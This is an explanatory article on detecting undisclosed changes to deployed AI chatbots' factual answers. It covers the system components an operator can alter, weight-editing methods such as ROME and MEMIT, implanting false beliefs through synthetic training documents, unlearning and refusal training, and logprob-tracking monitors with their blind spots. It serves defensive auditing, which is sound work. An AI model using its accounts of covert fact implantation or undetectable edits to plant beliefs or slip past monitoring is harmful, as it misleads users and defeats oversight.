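# Verifying that a deployed AI model's factual knowledge has not been altered without notice

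## What a deployed model is made of, and what can be changed without notice

Verifying a deployed AI model's factual knowledge means checking whether its answers to factual questions have changed and, if so, whether anyone announced the change. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all depend on large language models, programs that write text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. These systems usually run on their operators' computers, so an operator can change a model for every user at once, and users have no old copy to compare with the new one. An intruder who gets into those computers can do the same, and so can a government that runs a chatbot or pressures a company that does.

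An answer depends on more than the model, though. Suppose that the fictional Velmar Dam burst in 1974 and that an official inquiry counted 212 dead. If a user asks a chatbot how many people died, a change in any of seven parts of the system could make it reply with something other than "212".

### From the question to the answer

The weights are the numbers inside a model, set by training, that determine how it responds to an input. Further training can change the model's answer to the dam question. So can a knowledge edit, a change to the weights meant to alter one or a few facts and leave the rest alone. Either could make the model answer "40" in every product that uses those weights. An operator might also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantization), which could unintentionally change the answer if the model only barely favoured one figure over another.

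The operator places a system prompt before the user's message, with instructions that the user usually cannot see. A line telling the model to describe the death toll as disputed would be enough to change its answer, with the weights untouched. These prompts are long and change often. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) counts 12 dated releases of the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude Sonnet, with an average of 1,319 words added or removed from one to the next. A single instruction can matter a good deal. Anthropic says that on April 16, 2026, it told Claude Code, its programming assistant, to be less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later. It was one of three changes behind six weeks of complaints, which the engineers at first found hard to tell from ordinary variation in user feedback.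 The weights did not change during this period, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web or a store of documents and paste what they find into the text the model reads. If the operator drops the inquiry's report from the index, the model may answer from a newspaper from the first morning, when rescuers had found 40 bodies. The answer can also change without the operator doing anything, because the page that the search finds may have changed.

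A router sends each question to one of several models. A large model may answer "212" where a small one guesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists among the problems evaluators face that providers switch to weaker or quantized models at busy times without telling anyone.

An output filter may block an answer after the model has written it. If someone adds dam disasters to the filter's forbidden subjects, the user gets a refusal even though the model produced "212". Some services also cache answers and give them to the next person who asks the same question. Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* that America.gov, the US government's chatbot, may reuse answers for up to two hours. A service can therefore keep returning a cached "212" after its configuration has changed, which hides the change from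 anyone who checks before the cached answer expires.

The remaining parts are the chips and the software that runs the model on them. In August and September 2025, three separate infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's output, according to InfoQ (2025). A fault of this kind could garble the dam's death toll for some users but not others.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes into three layers: the model itself, the system around it (prompts, filters, retrieval and routing), and the surface, which covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which software sends questions. The paper objects that governance rules apply mostly to the model, while many of the changes happen in the system around it.

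A change can also affect one way of accessing a model but not another. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream evolutionary biology rejects. Around the end of October 2025, the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave ratings from 10 to 92. About two weeks later, its ratings were between 70 and 75. The average rating through the API was 24.8 both times, so an auditor who tested only the API would have reported no change. xAI published no documentation of a change. The timing fits a post about new system prompts that Elon Musk shared on November 7, but the researchers say they do not know the cause.

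### Chance, and the names of versions

Some differences between answers need no change at all. A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that may be a word or part of one. At each step it computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random in proportion to them. The formula, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give it, is

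$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where P is the probability of token i and T is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. Say that only two tokens are in the running for the dam, "212" with a score of 3 and "40" with a score of 1. At T = 1 the software draws "212" about 88 times in a hundred. At T = 2 that falls to 73, at T = 0.5 it rises to 98, and at a temperature of 0 the software simply takes the top token every time. The log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability at T = 1, here about −0.13 for "212". So at T = 1 roughly one user in eight gets a false death toll from a system that nobody has touched.

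A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts diverged because a server processes requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how many requests other people are sending. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. When the team substituted arithmetic routines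 that work the same way at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generating them took longer.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tested several models on several kinds of chip and found that the variation from rounding was significant for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. So if "212" had a probability of 0.99 last month and most answers today read "40", rounding is not the reason. Refusals can also vary between runs. Scarso and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat declined to rate the ethnonationalist claim in 6 of 20 runs at temperature 0 and gave a number in the rest, so a single refusal is very weak evidence that a model has been altered.

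A provider can also change which model a name refers to. Software reaches a model at an endpoint, the address at which the provider serves it, and requests it by name. A general name leads to the newest release or to whichever version the provider currently recommends. In July 2026 the name `gpt-5.6` led to a model called `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and by Abraham and Bucknall's count the name `deepseek-chat` stayed the same through ten documented releases over nineteen months. A pinned version is a name, usually with a date in it, that the provider says will keep pointing to the same model. A name without a date may still be pinned, because Anthropic dropped dates with its Claude 4.6 generation. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is pinned, while the older `claude-sonnet-4-5` is a general name that leads to the latest dated version.

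Providers also differ in what they keep fixed when a user pins a model version. In 2023 OpenAI promised not to make changes that would affect a pinned model's outputs, according to a passage a user later quoted in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Anthropic promises less in *Model IDs and versioning*. The weights stay fixed for each model name, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Pinning a version and setting the temperature to 0 therefore still leaves much of the system free to change. Users also have to trust the provider, because none of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering was the one in the documentation. Of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API,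 none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

### What counts as an undisclosed alteration

An undisclosed alteration is a change to what a deployed system says or refuses to say that its operator did not announce. The definition applies regardless of motive, so it covers a censor's edit, a clumsy filter update, and tampering by an intruder whom the operator has not yet noticed. Abraham and Bucknall's "silent update" is a similar concept, but it covers any material change in behaviour, including coding skill, and a disclosure must tie the change to a named version and a date. That requirement seems right for factual answers too, because users cannot learn from a release note promising "improved accuracy" that the system now gives the death toll at Velmar as 40.

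Not every new answer is an alteration in this sense. Suppose the inquiry reopens in 2026 and raises its count to 219. If the operator retrains the model to use the new count and says so in its release notes, that is an announced correction. A chatbot with web search may start answering "219" the same afternoon because it finds the new count online, with nobody at the company involved. Both look like an unannounced edit on the screen, so a checker has to look outside the system, at the release notes and dated records of the fact, to tell them apart. If the answer is 219 on Monday, 212 on Tuesday and 219 again on Wednesday, the first thing to suspect is chance or a cache, which a checker can test by asking many more times.

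The altered answer may be false, incomplete or missing altogether. "Forty people died" is false, and anyone with the inquiry's report can see that at once. "The Velmar Dam burst in 1974 after weeks of rain" is an omission if the system used to give the death toll in reply to the same question. This is harder to catch because every word is true, and a reader will notice the omission only by comparing the answer with an earlier, fuller one or by pressing for the number. "I can't discuss that" is a refusal, which is easy to see but hard to interpret. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the ethnonationalist claim in all 15 of Scarso and colleagues' runs on the web but rated it 25 every time through the API, which suggests that something around the weights caused the refusals. Even so, a refusal doesn't prove suppression, and the researchers thought refusing was the most defensible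 response in their study.

### Who can see what

How well anyone can apply these distinctions depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which allows only sending questions and reading answers, from white-box access to a model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) adds a grey-box level between black-box and white-box, with partial signals such as logprobs. A slightly different division is more useful for finding an altered fact, because it has to include proof of which model is running.

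| Access | What the checker gets | What it could show about the dam | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Written answers | "212" has become "40", or a refusal | Everyone |
| Text with log probabilities | Also the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | "212" has slipped from 88% to 70%, though most answers still read "212" | Users of some APIs, some auditors |
| Full weights | The model's numbers and its internal activity | The weights differ from last month's, and where | The developer; anyone, if the developer has published them |
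| Evidence from the serving hardware | Attestation: signed evidence about which software, and possibly which weights, the machine is running | The weights answering are, or are not, the ones that somebody examined | Hardly anyone outside the operator |

The rows are not cumulative, because the weights contain no trace of a system prompt or a filter. An auditor with the complete weights file could therefore miss a change that any user might notice by chance. The model's output text reflects every component at once, but it gives little indication of which one caused a change.

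An ordinary user sees only the model's text output. A developer may also be able to get logprobs. When Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from dozens of providers, 23% of those they could reach returned logprobs on request. An auditor under contract to the company often has little more access than that, and only briefly. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators rarely if ever see model internals and have limited means of telling when a provider has changed the model during a test.

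Governments do somewhat better. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes external auditors, whom the company hires, from independent third-party auditors such as regulators. So far, that independence has not brought much deeper access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as an example of unusually good access. Yet as of January 2026, it reported no known access in such arrangements beyond API-level testing and extras such as some private documents, the model's written reasoning and versions without the usual safeguards. The developers decided how much to show. By contrast, a government that runs its own chatbot on published weights holds the model file and writes the system prompt itself.

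Each check helps establish whether anything has changed, what has changed, or who changed it and with what disclosure. The system's text output is often enough to show that something has changed. Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum for any audit partly because its findings clearly apply to the system in use. Identifying which facts changed, and in which component, requires well-chosen questions and, for an edit to the model itself, preferably access to the weights. Cen and Alur concede that querying a system cannot reveal its developers' intentions. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on X. xAI's side blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third, but an outsider could not have distinguished these causes from Grok's answers.

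## How a fact or a refusal is altered, and the traces this leaves

Someone who wants a chatbot to give a different answer can rewrite a small part of the model's weights, train it further, keep certain texts out of its training data, or change only the prompt or filters. The altered answer may look the same whichever method is used, but answers to related questions often differ because the methods change very different amounts of the model.

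Suppose Ada Morell, the fictional engineer who designed the Velmar Dam, was born in Turin, but the model now gives her birthplace as Lyon.

### Rewriting one fact

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where an early model, GPT-2 XL, retrieves facts. For 1,000 factual statements, they scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single internal state, in layer 15 at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

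ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method they built on this finding, changes one matrix in one such layer. In GPT-J, another early open model, the default is layer 6, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). ROME treats the matrix, W, as a lookup table. A key k, a list of numbers that stands for the subject, goes in. A value, Wk, which carries what the model recalls about that subject, comes out. The edit is

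$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

W′ is the edited matrix. k\* is the key for Ada Morell, which ROME gets by averaging the matrix's input at the last token of her name over a set of short texts. v\* is the new value, which ROME finds by searching for one that makes the model complete "Ada Morell was born in the city of" with "Lyon", while penalising changes to how the model continues "Ada Morell is a". C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of many ordinary inputs, so it records which directions keys commonly point in. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that W′k\* equals v\* exactly.

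For any other input with key k, the matrix's output shifts by

$$\Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for Morell's own key and near 0 for a key that has little in common with hers, so unrelated answers barely change. Suppose keys had only two entries, k\* was (1, 2), and C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A key of (2, 0) would get 12% of the full shift, and a closer key, (1, 1.5), would get 76%. Without C, the key (2, 0) would get 40%. C lowers that figure by discounting the direction that many keys share.

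Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one for practically every direct question and for 96.4% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects, such as other people born in Turin, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

Other facts about Morell are more likely to change. ROME takes the key from her name, so a question about her employer produces nearly the same key and gets nearly the full shift. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) reports that after ROME edits, GPT-2 got only 37.6% right on facts about the edited subject that the edit should have left alone, all of which it had known before. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*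 (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same changed, and they changed more often the closer their keys were to the edited one. A user may therefore notice a wrong answer about Morell's career before anyone asks where she was born.

Another possible trace is overconfidence in the edited answer. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) compared edited and unedited facts in GPT-J and found that ROME sharply raised the probabilities of the edited answers. The effect was smaller with MEMIT, ROME's successor. A checker with access to logprobs could look for this, and one with access to the weights could look for the edit itself, since ROME adds a multiple of the same row of numbers to every row of the matrix it edits.

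*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 simultaneous edits, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of direct questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, almost the same as the original model's 27.0%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced accuracy on unrelated questions to 0.9%. MEMIT also does damage when it is used to edit one fact after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse as these edits accumulated.

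### Why related answers may not follow

If Morell was born in Lyon, then several other answers have to change too.

| Question | Old answer | Answer consistent with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Ada Morell born? | Turin | Lyon |
| In which country was she born? | Italy | France |
| What is the main language of her birthplace? | Italian | French |
| Is her birthplace closer to Milan or to Geneva? | Milan | Geneva |
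| Where was the designer of the Velmar Dam born? | Turin | Lyon |
| Which dam engineer was born in Turin? | Ada Morell | Someone else |

ROME directly targets only the first row. It set v\* to make the model produce "Lyon" after a prompt about her city of birth, but the model may have learned separately that she was Italian. The last row can fail because each edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits.

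The question about the dam's designer fails for a different reason. Morell's name isn't in it, so the model has to work out who the designer was before it can recall where she was born. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traced 100 two-step questions through GPT-2 Large and found that the early layers, up to about the tenth, fetch single facts, while activity around layers 17 to 22 may reflect the model combining them. If "Morell" emerges only after the edited layer, her key never passes through the edited matrix. The model then uses the old fact, as *CaKE* (2025) explains.

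Newer methods have the same problem. AlphaEdit, which is related to ROME, limits its changes to directions that a sample of other facts doesn't use. *SUIT* (2025) reports tests on 100 edits to well-known subjects, in which AlphaEdit got 21% of the logically implied facts right and MEMIT got 19%. Both scored zero on questions that described the subject instead of naming it.

A wrong answer to an implied question isn't always the old answer, though. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME on Meta's LLaMA model. The old answer came back in 20.5% of them, the model said something like "unknown" in 45%, and the rest were new errors or unrelated text. A checker who asks for Morell's country should therefore treat "Spain" or "it is a mystery" as a warning as much as "Italy".

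Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, measured how often the old fact can be recovered by asking in steps. They have a model explain a fact, such as Harry Potter's schooling at Hogwarts, and extract the linked facts it mentions. People then correct the resulting map, which yields chains of up to five simple questions leading from Potter to Hogwarts. One chain asks for his house, Gryffindor, and then for the school it belongs to. The benchmark has 1,406 chains. The score, Indirect Fact Recovery (IFR), is

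$$\mathrm{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\cdot\frac{R'_i}{R_i}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}$$

where nᵢ is the number of questions in chain i, Rᵢ is the product of the probabilities of the original answers along the chain before the edit, and R′ᵢ is the same product afterwards. Short chains count for more. An IFR of 1 means that the old fact is as easy to reach as ever, and 0 means that no chain leads to it.

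After AlphaEdit changed Potter's school to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B, the edit counted as a complete success on the direct question. Yet 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts, and the IFR was 0.78. The direct question on its own scored only 0.20. Among the longer chains, those with two steps leaked most, at 0.81, and those with five steps least, at 0.40. Across the whole benchmark, the same model gave these results:

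| Editing method | Edits that worked on the direct question | IFR | Surrounding facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 95.8% | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 79.2% | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| RECT | 70.8% | 0.487 | 0.823 |
| PRUNE | 87.5% | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 83.3% | 0.134 | 0.685 |

ROME looks best at removing the old fact, but largely because it damages the links in between. The last column compares the probability of correct answers about surrounding facts before and after the edit, and with ROME it fell by nearly a third. Either result helps a checker, who will find the old answer or errors in the surrounding facts. The numbers are rough, since the benchmark covers only about two dozen edited facts and the largest model has 8 billion weights. The trade-off is also less consistent on Qwen2.5-7B, where PRUNE had an IFR of 0.514 and still preserved less than AlphaEdit did.

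For Morell, the combination of "Lyon" with "Italy" and "Milan" suggests a narrow edit, because a model that had learned the new birthplace from ordinary text should also have learned at least some of its consequences. However, unedited models can also give contradictory answers. Cohen and colleagues counted only the implied questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, and a checker likewise needs a record of which ones an earlier version answered correctly.

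### Training the model further

Further training (fine-tuning) on chosen examples can adjust every weight, a few layers, or only small added matrices that leave the original weights unchanged, a technique called LoRA. Crude training also changes answers about related subjects. When Meng and colleagues trained a single layer of GPT-J on one false statement at a time, the new answer always became more likely than the true one, but the true answer remained more likely for only 10.3% of similar subjects, down from 83.0%. In our example, the model would also have answered Lyon for many other natives of Turin. Strictly limiting how far the weights could move kept the figure for similar subjects at 78.6%, but the new answer was then more likely for only 47.9% of rephrased questions. A checker who asked the same question in several ways would have got both cities as answers.

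Training on many varied documents alters a model's knowledge more thoroughly than direct editing does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated a false claim as true, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on them with LoRA. One of the 24 claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model wrote the wrong temperature into code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimate of what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. It usually kept asserting the claim when another model argued against it for four turns. AlphaEdit did poorly on all of these tests, even though the researchers broke each claim into many separate edits.

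If someone changed Morell's birthplace this way, every answer in the table might become French, without the contradictions that reveal a narrow edit. The new answer would still differ from an earlier version's and from the historical record. The model might also bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions, as models trained only on the synthetic documents tended to do. Implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge were also fragile. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

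### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose a fact or a subject. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes editing as pulling a model's answers towards a new fact and unlearning as pulling them towards a neutral blank, while both try to leave everything else unchanged. The researchers compared the editing method AlphaEdit with the unlearning method ReLearn on 13 open models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to map linked knowledge in biology, economics, history and physics, from broad ideas, such as the DNA double helix, to details, such as the year of its discovery. They changed knowledge at each level with between 1 and 10,000 training examples, then asked the models four-option questions about the target, its reverse, its consequences and unrelated matters.

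Editing tended to change knowledge it should have left alone, while unlearning tended to leave too much of the old knowledge in place. On open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues measured the first problem at 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, and the second at 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning. The changed fact also contradicted related facts more often after editing (30%) than after unlearning (12%). Updates to history were the least successful, so remnants of an old answer may be easier to find there than in economics.

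The weights changed more when the model was trained on more examples. On a relative scale from 0 to 1, editing changed them by 0.05 with one example and 0.63 with 10,000, and unlearning changed them by 0.01 and 0.95. Editing mostly rotated the model's internal directions slightly, while unlearning shrank some of them, which reduced what the model could express.

These results are weaker evidence about true forgetting than the word "unlearning" suggests, because the team set up ReLearn to replace the old fact with a new one. Many of the changes also largely failed. With ten examples on Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the updated facts was 25% for editing, the same as guessing among four options, and 16.7% for unlearning. Editing did reach 50–60% in economics. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the effects of editing spread furthest from broad concepts or from specific facts, so a checker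 can't rely on it to choose which neighbouring questions to ask.

A developer can also keep a subject out of the training data from the start, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with cyberattack material for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. A model trained afresh on filtered data differs from its predecessor in nearly every weight, so a checker can learn nothing about the missing subject from how much the weights changed. The likely sign is missing knowledge across the whole subject. If every text about Morell were removed, the model should be vague or guess about her career and her dams as well as her birthplace. Such a gap is easier to see than a single edit, but harder to attribute to a deliberate decision, because models learn little about obscure people anyway.

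### Training the model to refuse

A developer can train a model to decline questions about Morell without removing what it knows about her. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises the research on how refusal works. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusals depend on a direction in a model's internal activity, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers. Suppressing the pattern stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later work found a family of such directions. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues showed that models use separate mechanisms to recognise a request as harmful and to refuse it. A model that starts refusing to discuss the dam may therefore still know the death toll, and it may not represent the subject as harmful.

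*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that refusals on grounds of safety or content policy resemble each other internally more than they resemble "I am not able to do that" or "your question is unclear". The categories also share a common core, and strengthening refusal along any category's direction led to the same trade-off with refusals of harmless requests. Someone without access to the model's internals can therefore look for new refusals on harmless neighbouring questions, such as those about dam engineering in general. Depending on the method, training can change every weight or only add a small LoRA component.

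### Changing only what surrounds the model

A system prompt changes none of the weights, yet it can affect more of a model's answers about related facts than a weight edit does. Cohen and colleagues placed a sentence such as "Imagine that Ada Morell had been born in Lyon" before each question. On LLaMA, this scored an average of 29 percentage points higher across their tests than the weight-editing method ROME, probably because the new fact was in the model's context while it worked out the consequences.

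Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts for each false claim and kept the most convincing one. The prompted model used the claim in its code and estimates, much as the trained model did. But it often dropped the claim when another model argued against it, or when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles. If the chatbot says Lyon, France and Geneva, then returns to Turin as soon as a user objects, a prompt is a more likely cause than an edit to the weights. This is only a guess, because a poorly trained model or an unaltered one can also change its answer when challenged.

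An output filter that searches for Morell's name will also block harmless sentences that contain it. It may still allow a normal answer to a question about "the designer of the Velmar Dam" if the answer doesn't include the name.

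## Detecting that something has changed

Most of these traces are visible only to someone who knows how the system answered before. The cheapest way to keep a record of its answers is to monitor the endpoint with a program that sends the same short request every hour or day and raises an alarm when the responses stop resembling the earlier ones. The request doesn't have to concern the facts that may have been altered, and the best-tested method sends only the letter "x".

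### What to record

Detection starts with a reference sample, a set of answers recorded before an update for comparison with later ones. Each record needs the exact model name, the provider, the date and time, the full prompt and every setting sent with it, including temperature, maximum length and any limit on reasoning. The provider matters because a gateway such as OpenRouter may offer the same model from several companies.

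The record should also keep the raw responses, not just a summary such as "answered correctly". Chauvin and colleagues found one case, on an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, in which the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. They suspect a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. An investigator would need the text to notice this change, and without the probabilities might suspect a new model.

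One answer per prompt isn't enough to detect a change, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. The methods below use 10 to 50 responses per prompt, or several hundred short ones in total. Once the provider has withdrawn the old version, a checker can collect responses from it only if the developer has published the weights and the checker can run them.

### Log probability tracking

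Chauvin and colleagues describe a method they call logprob tracking, which works on endpoints that return logprobs. A program sends "x" and asks for one token of output. The endpoint returns that token and the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates, depending on the provider. These logprobs vary slightly between requests because of the batching and rounding described earlier, so the program repeats the request and averages the logprobs for each token. If a token is missing from one response's list, the program gives it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

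The program then compares the old averages with the new ones. The test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{new}}\right|$$

where n is the number of different tokens seen and āᵢ is the average logprob of token i. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Old average | New average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x" | −0.40 | −0.55 | 0.15 |
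| "The" | −1.90 | −1.50 | 0.40 |
| "It" | −3.20 | −3.25 | 0.05 |

S is the average of the last column, 0.20. A permutation test can show whether that is more than the endpoint's normal fluctuation would produce. With ten old responses and ten new ones, the program mixes all 20, deals them at random into two groups of ten and computes S again. It does this, say, 1,000 times. If only three of the shuffles give an S of 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

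A single-letter prompt can help detect a change to a model because ordinary fine-tuning and quantization alter nearly all the weights, which affects even the responses to prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change. Longer prompts barely helped, with accuracy differing by about one percentage point between the shortest prompt tested and the longest, which was 33 tokens.

### How small a change it can detect

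To test this, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 slightly altered versions of a model. Some versions were fine-tuned on ordinary chatbot conversations for between 1 and 512 steps, with one example per step. Others were fine-tuned with LoRA, had some of their weights removed (pruning), or had random noise added to every weight. The team applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and used the resulting 290 altered versions to compare logprob tracking with two other methods.

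One of these uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, and compares the share of correct answers to each question. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares longer texts and is discussed below.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

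AUC is the probability that a test on an altered model gives a higher score than a test on an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944), so overall accuracy alone doesn't show that logprob tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. The very large difference in price matters in practice, though. A project called DailyBench, which ran a broad benchmark on five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

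Logprob tracking also detected smaller changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while one in 16 had to be removed for the algebra questions to detect a change, and half for Model Equality Testing. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The yearly costs assume the team's prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and one request per prompt per hour. At that rate, ten new responses take ten hours to collect, so monitoring that costs $0.14 a year would give a warning within a day or so.

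LoRA fine-tuning was hard for all three methods to detect because it moved the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning. On the smallest model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA, and LoRA took 256 steps to move them as far as one ordinary step. TinyChange uses the same very low learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step) for both, so training a LoRA at a higher rate would leave a larger trace. The result is still a concern for detecting altered facts, because Slocum and colleagues used LoRA to implant their false claims.

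### Four months of monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it. They didn't know when changes had really happened, so they used strict criteria for detecting one. S had to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

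Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year. The 14 xAI endpoints had one suspected change, on Grok 4, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, partly because such models made up most of the sample (OpenAI and xAI together accounted for only 33 endpoints). People often choose an open model because they expect it to stay the same, but a company hosting the model can still alter the version it serves.

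The count of zero changes for OpenAI is evidence against large changes only. An S of 1.0 means that the logprobs of the listed tokens moved by 1 on average, so a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. If the probability of "212" fell from 88% to 70% in answers about the Velmar Dam, its logprob would move by only 0.23. This study would not have counted a shift of that size in the responses to "x" as a change, even if the shift had been perfectly consistent.

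In June and July 2025 the team asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, so outsiders may not get an explanation even when they have documented a suspected change well.

Providers can also make the method harder to use. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on September 24, 2025, OpenAI started rejecting GPT-4.1 requests for fewer than 16 output tokens if they came through OpenRouter, but not if they came through its own API. This blocked one-token probes sent through OpenRouter. A checker could request 16 tokens and use only the first, which would cost about $1.70 a year at the same prices.

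Most endpoints return no logprobs, which is a bigger obstacle. Providers have some reason to withhold them, since researchers have used logprobs to work out confidential details of a model's design. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, asks providers to return them at least for open models and for models behind the frontier, where theft is less of a concern.

### Comparing only the text

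Without logprobs, a checker has to infer the probabilities from the model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compares two collections of longer answers to the same prompts. In the experiments, the model continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, each for up to 50 tokens.

Their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. "212 people died" and "40 people died" match at two positions out of three, if each word is a token. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should match a new one about as often as it matches another old one. The test therefore computes

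$$D = \overline{m}_{\text{old,old}} + \overline{m}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\overline{m}_{\text{old,new}}$$

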